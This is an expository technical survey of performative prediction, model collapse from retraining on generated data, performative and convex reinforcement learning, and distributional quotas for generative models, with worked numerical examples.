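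The construction shows why stable points can be hard to find as soon as ρ exceeds 1. It starts with any continuous map T whose fixed points (values with T(θ) = θ) are hard to find. The outcome is (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) and the loss is squared error, so refitting returns this outcome, and the stable points are the fixed points of T. When λ is small, the outcome mostly repeats the prediction, so ρ is barely above 1, but the fixed points of T are still as hard to find.

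A small λ makes approximate answers less informative. If λ is 0.01 and a refit moves the model by only 0.001, T may still move it by 0.1. Accordingly, Anagnostides and colleagues find that efficient algorithms still exist slightly above 1 if the excess is tiny compared with the required precision. Otherwise, the problem remains PPAD-hard even with squared error and an outcome that is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. This result concerns the worst case among models with many parameters, and particular applications may be much easier.

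### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by letting the developer choose a model at random for each deployment. A mixture is stable, up to a small tolerance, if

E[ DPR(θ, θ) ] ≤ E[ DPR(θ, φ) ] + tolerance, for every single model φ

where θ comes from the mixture. In words, if one pools all the data that the mixture produces, no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on them.

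A developer can find such a mixture with any no-regret algorithm. In each round, these algorithms choose a model, observe a loss, and update. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and "no regret" means the average regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that an equally weighted mixture of all the models such an algorithm has deployed is stable to within a tolerance equal to the average regret.

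The result holds for any distribution map, including discontinuous ones, because no-regret guarantees apply even against an opponent who sees the chosen model and then picks the worst possible data. Borrowers, students or drivers who react to a model can't produce worse data than that opponent. The rest of the proof shows that random sampling error averages out.

Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses. In the school example, the best refit to all past data is the average outcome so far:

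| Round | Prediction, latest data only | Outcome | Prediction, all past data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3/5 | 0 |

If each model is trained only on the latest data, one outcome determines the whole next model, but if it is trained on all past data, the hundredth outcome moves the average by less than 0.01. The next outcome pulls the average down if it is above ½ and pushes it up otherwise, so it swings around ½ by less and less. After 100 rounds, the mixture of all 100 models has an average loss of about 0.275, while the best single model on the same data would have had a loss of 0.25. The models end up near the performative optimum in this example, but that does not always happen.

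Randomising alone would not have worked. An even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1" produces equal numbers of dropouts and graduates. Its loss is 1, while a constant prediction of ½ would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data.

Deploying a hundred models may be impractical for an organisation that can only update a few times a year. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number of deployments to roughly d log(1/tolerance), where d is the number of parameters. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/tolerance. The new algorithm uses each deployment to rule out part of the parameter space. It needs far fewer deployments for a credit model with 20 parameters, but doesn't help with a neural network that has billions.

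### What a stable mixture does not promise

A stable mixture may perform badly. If the coin has no tilt of its own (μ = 0) and the model influences it strongly (ε = 0.8), with θ between −0.5 and 0.5, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.6θ². A model with θ = 0.5 predicts heads with certainty when X is +1 and is right 90% of the time, for a loss of 0.10. But the tilt in the data is only 0.4, so retraining moves θ to 0.4, where the loss is 0.154. Because ρ is 0.8, the contraction theorem guarantees that further retraining converges to θ = 0, where the loss is 0.25, the highest for any θ in this range.

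So a developer who finds that refitting would not reduce the loss still does not know whether a different model would have led to better outcomes.

Stability also applies only to the average over the mixture. In the school example, a model that predicts exactly ½ always produces a dropout, so predicting 1 would have been right on its data. The prediction of ½ looks good only when the developer pools that data with data from models slightly above ½, which produce graduates. When ρ is at most 1, the developer may be able to stop randomising, because Farina and Perdomo show that averaging the parameters of a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model.

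The biggest gap for modern AI is that these guarantees need a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. The follow-up's counterexample uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which is low when the prediction θ is far from the outcome z. Suppose θ is between 0 and 1 and the outcome always equals the prediction. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1, and for any mixture, either "always 0" or "always 1" would have had a loss at least ¼ lower on the same data.

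### When strong influence is harmless

Some loops settle on something useful even though the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that outcomes have a component that does not depend on the model. A video's watch time, for instance, may depend on its quality and on how prominently the site displays it, which in turn depends on the predicted watch time:

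watch time = 0.1 × quality + b × prediction

If b is 0.9, each refit keeps 90% of the old prediction and adds 10% of the quality. Errors in the first model shrink by 10% per round, so the prediction converges to the quality, even though 90% of the signal came from the site's own ranking.

If b is 3, plain retraining diverges. A stable point still exists, but the prediction there is −0.05 times the quality, so the site ranks the worst videos first. Because the site hides the good videos, the watch times match this ranking. Hardt's remedy adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides each refit by 1 + δ. With δ = 6, retraining converges to 0.025 times the quality, which gives the wrong watch times but the right order of videos. This convergence is compatible with the hardness result because the influence has a very simple form and the limit is not a stable point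 of the original loss.

The predictions rank the videos correctly only if promotion affects all videos equally. Suppose two videos have equal quality, but b is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1 and 0.2 times their quality. A recommender could end up favouring the videos that respond most to being recommended. Hardt's formulas cover this case, but using them to remove the distortion requires first estimating b for each video.

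### Models retrained on their own samples

A generative model that trains on its own output is a special case of performative prediction. The distribution map returns the model's own output distribution, and the loss is the negative log probability the model assigns to each sample. With unlimited samples, the best fit to a model's output is the same model, so every model is a stable point. Each refit on finite samples adds a small random error that later refits do not tend to correct.

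A Gaussian (a bell curve) loses variance on average when it is repeatedly refit to its own samples by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) recall in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that with n samples, the fitted variance averages (n − 1)/n times the variance of the distribution sampled. With 100 samples per round, this factor is 0.99, so about 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

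The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, which is less than the average because a few runs keep much more than the rest. Dividing by n − 1 corrects the bias and keeps the average variance constant, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero in every run. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to n.

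A word missing from one round's samples gets probability zero and can never return. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word with c occurrences in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−c/k). After 10 rounds, that is at least 39% for a word with 5 occurrences and over 99.9% for one with 100. They conclude that forgetting is slow when there are many samples and the fitting is nearly optimal.

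Researchers call this loss of variety and accuracy model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) traces the systematic study of collapse to experiments that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published in 2024. In those experiments, models first drifted and later lost rare events permanently. The results started a debate about whether training on web data would ruin future models, and researchers have since mostly studied which conditions prevent collapse.

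One way retraining can settle down is by using more data in each round. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), the model stays close to the truth without any fresh data if the sample size grows fast enough. In the Gaussian example, drawing 100 samples in the first round, 400 in the second, 900 in the third and so on would preserve about 98% of the variance on average, however many rounds follow.

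### What fresh data change

Web data contain human and generated text together, and developers can't reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer therefore study a Gaussian model that keeps all its past data and adds a batch in each round. Part of the batch is real, part comes from the current model, and nothing labels which is which. They prove that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if

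Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data) = ∞

Any fixed real share satisfies this condition, even 1%. With batches of constant size, the real share may shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/log(t) in round t works, but 1/√t doesn't. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean still never exceeds twice its initial value, because the original real data remain in the pool. Hardt derives the same condition for a language model with unlimited samples per round.

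Convergence may still be far too slow to be useful. As long as generated data make up less than half of each batch, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, only with a larger constant. Above half, the rate worsens quickly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations with a million data points, 90% to 95% of them generated, using a perfect detector to keep only the real ones increased the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

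They also retrained a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Image quality stayed better than at the start as long as each batch included some real data. Without real data, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate without limit. Contrary to the theory, quality eventually stopped improving when most of each batch was generated, perhaps because the model and training method were simple.

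Other recent papers sound more pessimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares of real data as insufficient. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model drifted steadily when 10% of each round's data were fresh but remained stable at 90%. Much of the difference comes from whether old data are kept for later rounds. In the diffusion study, each round used only fresh data and the current model's samples. Suppose 90% of a model's error carries over to the next model, and each round adds a new, independent error. The squared error settles at about 5.3 times that of a single round. If only 10% carries over, the factor is 1.01. A small share of fresh data can therefore prevent unlimited drift but still leave a much worse model.

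*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Turgeman and Tirer's result probably differs because their synthetic data come from a model that keeps improving, whereas synthetic data of fixed quality contribute the same errors at every scale. For language models, the theory supports keeping old human data and continuing to add new human data, but it doesn't establish a safe percentage of synthetic data.

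### What curation changes

People publish the model outputs they like and leave out others, and this selection changes the loop. The dinner recommender starts with 60% pasta, 30% curry and 10% soup. Suppose users keep every curry suggestion, 80% of the pasta and 50% of the soup, and the developer retrains on what they kept. Each option's new probability is its old one times its keep rate, divided by the average keep rate. This is a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, with the keep rate as the reward. Curry reaches 82% after 10 rounds and 98% after 20.

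So curated retraining works like reinforcement learning, although the developer only fits a model to data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites earlier work that found that retraining on filtered outputs implicitly optimises the preferences behind the filter, whether they come from people or a reward model. Filtering can prevent random drift in quality, but it also removes variety, as in the dinner example. Mixing in reference data limits the loss of variety. If half of every training set comes from the original distribution, the recommender settles at about 57% pasta, 36% curry and 7% soup.

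Real users disagree about which outputs to keep. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that retraining with mixed preferences can converge even when a contraction argument like Perdomo and colleagues' does not apply. The outcome is less predictable when several models train on one another's published outputs. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), interaction between models can amplify or weaken the effect of curation. It can even reverse the effect, so that selection by users makes a model fit their preferences less well.

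That paper also drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. In its setup, users come to like what the model shows them, then select outputs according to their new tastes, and the model trains on those outputs. The data in each round therefore depend on earlier models as well as the current one, so a distribution map that depends only on the current model no longer describes the loop.

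## What is a stationary point when the environment reacts to the policy?

A bank's credit model makes one prediction per applicant, but many programs act over many steps, and the people they deal with can change where each step leads. If a video site starts to favour long videos, viewers may enjoy each one less, and they may also become less likely to return the next day. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a framework for such cases. Deploying a policy π produces an environment with its own rewards and its own transitions, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action. Let

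V(π, π′) = the total reward of policy π′ in the environment that π produces

A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

A policy π is stable if no policy π′ has V(π, π′) > V(π, π). It is optimal if no policy π′ has V(π′, π′) > V(π, π).

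Mandal and colleagues show that these can differ, using an example with a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy takes a with probability θ, a earns ½ − εθ and b earns ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. The average reward is ½ + εθ − 2εθ².

| Policy | Average reward | Frozen-reward gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| never a (θ = 0) | ½ | 0 | ε |
| a one time in four (θ = ¼) | ½ + ε/8 | −ε/2 | 0 |

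The first policy is stable and the second is optimal. Retraining would move the second policy back towards the first, because b earns more than a whenever θ is above zero.

### Two meanings of "stationary"

A stationary point is a policy at which the gradient offers no first-order improvement, but papers in this field use different gradients. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) holds fixed the environment that π produces and checks whether a small change in π′ would raise V(π, π′). This is the frozen-reward gradient, with the transitions frozen too. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses the gradient of V(π, π), which also includes the effect of changing the policy on the environment.

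In the table, θ = 0 is stationary only in Mandal's sense and θ = ¼ only in Chen and Huang's, so a theorem that an algorithm "converges to a stationary point" could mean that it finds either policy. Chen and Huang point out that an optimal policy must be stationary in their sense, while stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

### What retraining needs

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the occupancy measure, so it favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions. The proof is harder than in performative prediction because a change in transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible.

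With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.01 for both rewards and transitions, the theorem requires a λ of about two million, even though the total reward is at most 10. A penalty of that size would almost entirely determine the policy. A far smaller λ was enough in the paper's simulation, where one agent steers across a grid and others may override it. Retraining with λ = 1 could converge unless the other agents reacted very sharply. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to a class of problems with many states, again with a penalty matched to the environment's sensitivity.

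### Local stability for any environment

In prediction, a developer can avoid smoothness conditions by deploying a mixture, since Farina and Perdomo showed that any no-regret learner yields a stable one. Mandal asks whether this also works in reinforcement learning. The developer draws a policy at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to the policy drawn. The mixture's global gap is the most that any single π′ would have gained in those same environments:

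global gap = max over π′ of E[ V(π, π′) − V(π, π) ]

A standard identity divides this gain among the states:

V(π, π′) − V(π, π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d′(s) A(s), summed over states s

A(s) is the gain from following π′ for one step from state s and then returning to π. The weight d′(s) is the discounted share of time that π′ spends in s. The local gap replaces d′(s) with d(s), the discounted share of time that π spends there. For a single policy, Mandal proves that the local gap is zero exactly when the policy is stationary with the environment held fixed.

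A policy can pass the local test because it never visits the states where it would do badly. Suppose a program can stay in a lobby, where it receives a reward of 0.5 per step, or move permanently to a room with two levers, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other giving none. Consider a policy that always stays in the lobby but would pull the lever with no reward if it ever entered the room. Its local gap is zero because entering gains nothing as long as the policy would pull the wrong lever, and the lever choice has zero weight as long as the policy never enters. The global gap is positive because a policy that entered and pulled the other lever would receive 1 per step.

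Mandal's algorithm for local stability runs a no-regret method called Hedge separately in every state. After each deployment it updates

π(a|s) ← π(a|s) × exp( η d(s) Q(s, a) ), rescaled to sum to one

where Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and η is the step size. With S states and A actions, an equal mixture of the first T policies has a local gap of at most

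√( S ln A / 2T ) / (1 − γ)²

As in prediction, the no-regret guarantee makes this hold however abruptly the environment reacts.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. For 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 7 million deployments, and halving it to 0.05 takes four times as many. The sample-based version also has to restart the environment from chosen states and actions, which a developer can do in a simulator but not with real viewers.

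### The survival chain

A policy can be locally stable and still have a large global gap, even if the program visits every state. Mandal shows this with an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. A program that survives a chain of stages earns 1 per step forever. At each stage it chooses between two actions, one safe and one risky. The first action is always the safe one in environment A, and the second is always the safe one in environment B. Each policy faces the environment in which it is less likely to survive.

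Suppose the chain has two stages and the risky action succeeds half the time. Half the deployed policies choose the first action 51% of the time at each stage and face environment B, while the other half choose it 49% of the time and face environment A. In both cases, the program survives each stage with probability 74.5% and the whole chain with probability 55.5%.

Switching to the first action at one stage alone barely helps. That action is safe in half the deployments, so the average chance of surviving the stage rises only from 74.5% to 75%. The same goes for the second action. As both kinds of policy approach an even split, the local gap shrinks to zero. (It would be exactly zero at the even split if a coin toss decided between A and B.)

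Switching at both stages helps much more, because both choices are then right in the same environment. "Always the first action" is certain to survive in A and survives 25% of the time in B, for an average of 62.5%.

No other mixture avoids this problem. An even split survives 56.25% of the time in the environment it faces, and no policy does better. In either environment, the survival rates of "always the first" and "always the second" average 62.5%, so whichever mixture is deployed, at least one of them would survive at least 62.5% of the time. With ten stages, no deployed policy survives more than 5.6% of the time, while one of the two alternatives would have survived at least 50% of the time.

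However, a large global gap doesn't mean that the developer should switch policies. The even split is the optimal policy here, but it fails the global test, as every policy does. If the developer deployed "always the first action" instead, that policy would face environment B and survive two stages only 25% of the time. The global test counts the alternative's success in environments that would disappear once the developer deployed it.

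### Why changing transitions break the mixture result

If only the rewards react to the policy, the result from prediction still holds. Each alternative policy then spends a fixed share of its time in each state, so low regret in every state implies low regret overall.

When transitions also react to the policy, these shares vary from one deployment to the next, and they can be largest where the alternative does well. The policy "always the first action" reaches the second stage every time in environment A, where its next choice is safe, but only half the time in B, where that choice is risky. The two actions can look equally good on average at each stage even when a consistent plan is much better. Mandal cites earlier work showing that no-regret learning with arbitrarily changing transitions is computationally hard, and also statistically hard when the learner sees only the results of its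 own actions.

An opponent can play the role of the chain's environment, which may seem contrived on its own. Mandal gives a two-player version with fixed rules in which the second player chooses which action is safe and benefits when the first player fails. The same separation between local and global stability appears in this version.

Global stability is approximately achievable if the policy can change the transitions only slightly. Mandal assumes that for every state and action, the next-state probabilities under any policy differ from one fixed reference by at most ε_P, adding up the absolute differences. Within that range they may jump abruptly, and the rewards may react in any way. A version of Hedge without the weight d(s) then has a global gap of at most

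√( ln A / 2T ) / (1 − γ)² + γε_P / (1 − γ)³

Longer training does not remove the second term. At γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, which lets a policy move half a percentage point of probability away from the reference, the term is 9 out of a possible 10, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.1 would require an ε_P of about 0.0001.

Mandal calls a floor of order γε_P/(1 − γ) unavoidable, but the proof concerns learners with limited data. In its example, the learner chooses among K actions, and all but one hidden action succeed half the time. The hidden action succeeds slightly more than half the time if the policy takes it less than half the time, and slightly less than half the time otherwise. With 20 actions and the values above, any learner that has seen at most about 8,300 episodes has an expected gap of at least 0.011 for some choice of the hidden action. A nearly stable mixture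 exists in this example, so more data could reduce the gap.

The best evidence for a floor that no amount of data removes is the two-stage survival chain, which gives a floor of only 0.0002 at these values. So some floor exists, but its size could be anywhere between 0.0002 and 9.

### When every stationary point is optimal

These results concern stability, but Chen and Huang ask when following the full gradient leads to the optimal policy. It may not, because V(π, π) can have several peaks. In the dinner recommender with a bonus for matching suggestions, for example, gradient ascent can end at always curry (1.25) or always pasta (1.05).

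Adding λ times the entropy of the output distribution can merge the peaks. In this example the objective has a single peak once λ reaches 0.25. At that value the best policy suggests curry 92% of the time and scores 1.20 before the entropy bonus. The developer gives up 0.05 of the score, but training reaches the same policy from any starting point.

Chen and Huang prove a general version. Let V(π) be the entropy-regularised value of π in its own environment, and let G be the largest first-order gain that the full gradient offers at π₀. For any other policy π₁,

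V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G/D − (μ/2) ‖π₁ − π₀‖²

The theorem requires D, the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state, to be above zero. G is zero at a stationary point. If μ is also at least zero, no π₁ can score higher, so every stationary point is optimal.

The number μ compares the regularisation with the environment's reaction. If the transitions are fixed and the rewards change linearly with the policy, at a rate of at most ε_r, μ is at least zero when

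λ ≥ 4ε_r √A / ( D³(1 − γ) )

Transitions that react to the policy add further terms, some of which grow with λ. If the transitions react strongly enough, no amount of regularisation satisfies the condition.

For the dinner recommender, which gives one answer per episode, the formula gives a λ of about 1.41, although 0.25 is enough. At 1.41, the best policy suggests curry only 54% of the time and scores 1.03 before the bonus, which is less than the score for always suggesting pasta, the worse of the two original peaks. The theorem guarantees an optimum of the regularised objective, but under strong regularisation that optimum can be a poor policy by the original measure.

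The paper's simulation is far from meeting the condition. It has 5 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and the reward for an action equals the probability of taking it. At least one of the 5 states is occupied at most a fifth of the time, so D is at most 0.2. The rewards alone would then require λ to be at least 20,000, but Chen and Huang used 0.5. At λ = 20,000, the entropy bonus could reach about 28,000 per step while the reward is at most 1, so the best policy would be almost uniformly random.

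Training in the simulation starts at the uniform policy, which is a stationary point but is not optimal. By symmetry, the full gradient there is the same for every action. The uniform policy has a regularised value of 18.9, while always taking the same action gives 20. Repeated retraining stayed at the uniform policy, but Chen and Huang's algorithm, which estimates the full gradient from the scores of slightly altered policies, moved away and did better. The experiment therefore supports the algorithm, but the theorem does not explain why it succeeded.

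*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for an alternative method. Its full-gradient algorithm gets within about 1/(1 − γ) of the optimum, a gap as large as the total discounted reward of a policy that earns 1 at every step.

None of these papers shows that a real system meets its conditions. Mandal calls the usual sensitivity assumptions "hard to verify" and notes that they can fail when other agents switch abruptly to their best response. Checking Chen and Huang's condition would require bounding how much rewards and transitions change across all policies, including ones the developer has never deployed.

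## Which goals need a score on the whole distribution of behaviour?

The environments in the last section reacted to the policy. Even when nothing reacts, a goal can depend on the whole policy because of what the designer wants. Suppose a developer wants half of a text generator's biographies to be about women. No single biography can meet or break that quota. A bonus for each biography of a woman would push the share towards 100%, and without a bonus there would be no pressure towards half.

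Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, worked on this problem with GPT-2, an early language model, which they had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women. They looked for the distribution that meets the quota with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, so that the text stays fluent. That distribution has the form

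p(x) ∝ a(x) exp( λφ(x) )

where a(x) is the original probability of text x, and φ(x) is 1 if x is about a woman and 0 otherwise. The quota requires 0.074 × exp(λ) = 0.926, so each biography of a woman has to become 12.5 times as likely relative to each biography of a man.

A fixed reward of 1 per biography of a woman, combined with a KL penalty, has the same optimum if the penalty's coefficient β is 0.40. This combination can therefore meet a quota, but only if the developer matches β to the model's starting share. With the same β, a model that started with 30% of its biographies about women would end with 84%.

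After training, the share of women rose to about 36%. The formula gives the right distribution, but a network that writes word by word still has to learn to sample from it.

### Quotas in current language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning can disturb a balance that a developer wants to keep. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) began with a model that used five languages about equally often when solving maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model concentrated on Chinese with one set of problems and on Spanish with another.

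Their remedy adds a second reward that depends on how often each language appears among the 16 answers to a problem. They derive this reward from a measure of distance between the actual shares P and the target shares P*. The reward for a category, here a language, is minus the derivative of that distance with respect to the category's share, plus a constant. The last two columns show the reward for a category with a target of 20%.

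| Distance | Reward for category z | Actual share 10% | Actual share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | P*(z) − P(z) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| KL, averaged over the target | P*(z)/P(z) − 1 | 1.00 | 19.00 |
| KL, averaged over the model's outputs | log( P*(z)/P(z) ) | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon, a symmetric relative of KL | ½ log( M(z)/P(z) ), where M is the average of P and P* | 0.20 | 1.18 |

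With squared distance, the reward for a category that has almost vanished is less than twice the reward for one at half its quota. The other three rewards increase much more as a category vanishes, and they came closer to the target in the experiments with unequal shares. None of them can directly bring back a category that no answer in the group uses, and a category with a 1% share is missing from 85% of groups of 16. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples in all five languages.

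A simpler idea is to write the quota into the prompt, which *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests as a baseline. If each request is separate, the model cannot see its earlier answers, so it has to randomise correctly every time. A small language model failed at this in *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026). When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, it gave heads a probability of 0.678, although it could usually name the distribution it was supposed to sample from.

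Giving one score to a whole group of samples doesn't help, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Arabi and colleagues instead gave each sample its own score, equal to twice the difference between its outcome's target probability and that outcome's share of the other samples. After training, the probability of heads was 0.041, which was much better but still eight times the target.

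The developer can also keep the randomness outside the model. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) adds the desired gender to each request for a biography, so an operator can produce a 50/50 or 75/25 split by choosing the requests. This works only if the operator controls the prompts and knows in advance which attribute matters.

A quota also has to specify the set of outputs it covers. A model that made every nurse a woman and every lawyer a man could meet an overall quota of half women. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) found that the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of the children's stories Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote about lawyers. The paper therefore sets a separate target of gender parity for each profession.

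### Why no fixed reward will do

In tasks with many steps, a designer can set similar goals for the occupancy measure d. A robot that should explore a building evenly can maximise the entropy −Σ d(s) log d(s), which is highest when it spends equal time in every room. A robot that should imitate a demonstrator can minimise Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a))², where d_E holds the demonstrator's frequencies. A quota fixes only some of the frequencies. Researchers call this field convex reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning with general utilities. (Some also read these problems as games among many identical learners, the subject of the next section.)

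Zahavy and colleagues use maximum entropy to prove that some goals have no equivalent fixed reward. For example, suppose a robot starts every step at the same junction, enters the left or the right room, and returns. Without memory, its only deterministic policies are "always left" and "always right", which both have an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when the robot splits its visits evenly, at log 2, or about 0.69. But under any fixed reward, at least one deterministic policy is among the best, so no fixed reward makes the even split the only best policy.

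The result depends on the environment as well as the goal. If the robot stayed in a room until it chose to switch, the deterministic policy "always switch" would make it visit both rooms equally.

### A game between the policy and its reward

Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem by changing the reward during training. Write the goal as minimising a convex function f(d), such as the negative entropy. A convex function never falls below its tangents and touches one at every point, so its value at d is the height of the highest tangent there:

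f(d) = max over λ of [ λ·d − f*(λ) ]

Here λ is the slope of a tangent, with one number for each state and action. The function f*(λ) = max over d of [ λ·d − f(d) ], called the Fenchel conjugate of f, sets the tangent's height.

Minimising f is now a two-player game. A policy player chooses d to make λ·d − f*(λ) small, and a cost player chooses λ to make it large. For a fixed λ, the policy player has an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward −λ. Each round has three steps:

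1. Average the occupancy measures of all policies so far.
2. Set the reward to −∇f at that average. For entropy, this means −log d(s), apart from a constant.
3. Train a policy that is best for this reward and add it to the collection.

Suppose the robot's first policy enters the left room 80% of the time.

| Round | Left room, average so far | Reward for left | Reward for right | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
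| 1 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | always right |
| 2 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 | always left |
| 3 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.92 | always right |
| 4 | 45% | 0.80 | 0.60 | always left |

After round 4 the average is 56%. Each new policy leaves one of the rooms unvisited, so the latest policy alone has an entropy of 0. The average approaches an even split because each new policy counts for less as the collection grows.

The general proof uses no-regret learning, which also produced stable mixtures in performative prediction. It works with the average of λ·d − f*(λ) over all rounds and with the average occupancy measure, d̄.

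1. The best single λ in hindsight would have given f(d̄). If the cost player's average regret is at most δ, the average is therefore at least f(d̄) − δ.
2. The optimal occupancy measure d° would have given at most f(d°), because no tangent rises above f. If the policy player's average regret is at most ε, the average is therefore at most f(d°) + ε.
3. It follows that f(d̄) ≤ f(d°) + ε + δ.

With standard algorithms, both regrets shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Because the environment doesn't react here and f is convex, no regret leads to the actual optimum, whereas in performative prediction it guaranteed only stability.

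A developer can also train one network instead of a collection. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves that the full gradient of a goal F(d) is the ordinary policy gradient with the derivative of F as the reward. The developer computes this derivative at the current occupancy measure and holds it fixed for the update. In the dinner recommender, this reward would give the variety bonus its full weight, whereas frozen updates gave it only half.

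The same method can be useful when the goal isn't concave. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) trained a set of policies for a simulated walker, with one reward for standing and another equal to the gradient of a diversity measure. Some policies made the walker stand on both legs, others on one leg or with its legs spread. The diversity measure isn't concave because it rewards distance between policies, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

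### Hidden convexity

Entropy is concave in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proves this with a small maze. In a maze of this kind, a first junction leads to two others. The left one leads to rooms A and B, and the right one to rooms B and C.

- Policy 1 goes left a third of the time and then always enters A. From the right junction, it splits evenly between B and C.
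- Policy 2 goes left two thirds of the time and then splits evenly between A and B. From the right junction, it always enters C.

Both policies visit each room a third of the time, which is optimal. But averaging their probabilities at each junction gives a policy that visits A and C each 37.5% of the time and B 25%. Averaging their occupancy measures keeps the even split.

A problem has hidden convexity if a change of variables makes it convex. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between δ and 2π − δ, where δ is a small positive number. The cosine is neither convex nor concave on this interval, but in terms of u = cos(x/2) it is the parabola 2u² − 1, so gradient descent on x can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. δ must be positive because the slope is also zero at x = 0, where the cosine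 is at its highest.

In reinforcement learning, the new variable is the occupancy measure d. It determines the policy through π(a|s) = d(s, a)/d(s), except in states the policy never visits. This exception is why the program in the previous section that never left the lobby could be stationary without being optimal.

When the change of variables is well behaved everywhere, every stationary point is globally optimal, and a gradient method can find the optimum without computing the new variables. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that a form of stochastic gradient descent gets within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε³ samples, or about 1/ε if the curvature of the convex version stays above a positive constant. The constants in these bounds can still be enormous. They cite a hidden-convex function on which the number of steps every descent method needs from a certain starting point grows exponentially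 with the number of variables.

Another obstacle is that the program has to estimate the occupancy measure, because the reward depends on it. Counting visits fails when there are too many states to visit each one often. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, fit a parametric model, such as a neural network, to the states that the policy visits. The estimation error then depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of states. Under further assumptions, they prove convergence to a global optimum for concave goals, but only to a stationary point for non-concave ones.

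*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) also deals with exploration, since a policy may have to find states it has never seen. If the program learns only from fresh runs of its current policy, it needs about 1/ε⁴ runs to reach an error of ε. Reusing old runs reduces this to about 1/ε², so halving the error takes 4 times as many runs instead of 16. Both rates match known results for ordinary reinforcement learning in similar settings. The theorems assume that the transition probabilities are linear in features the developer knows. They guarantee the performance of a mixture of all the policies trained.

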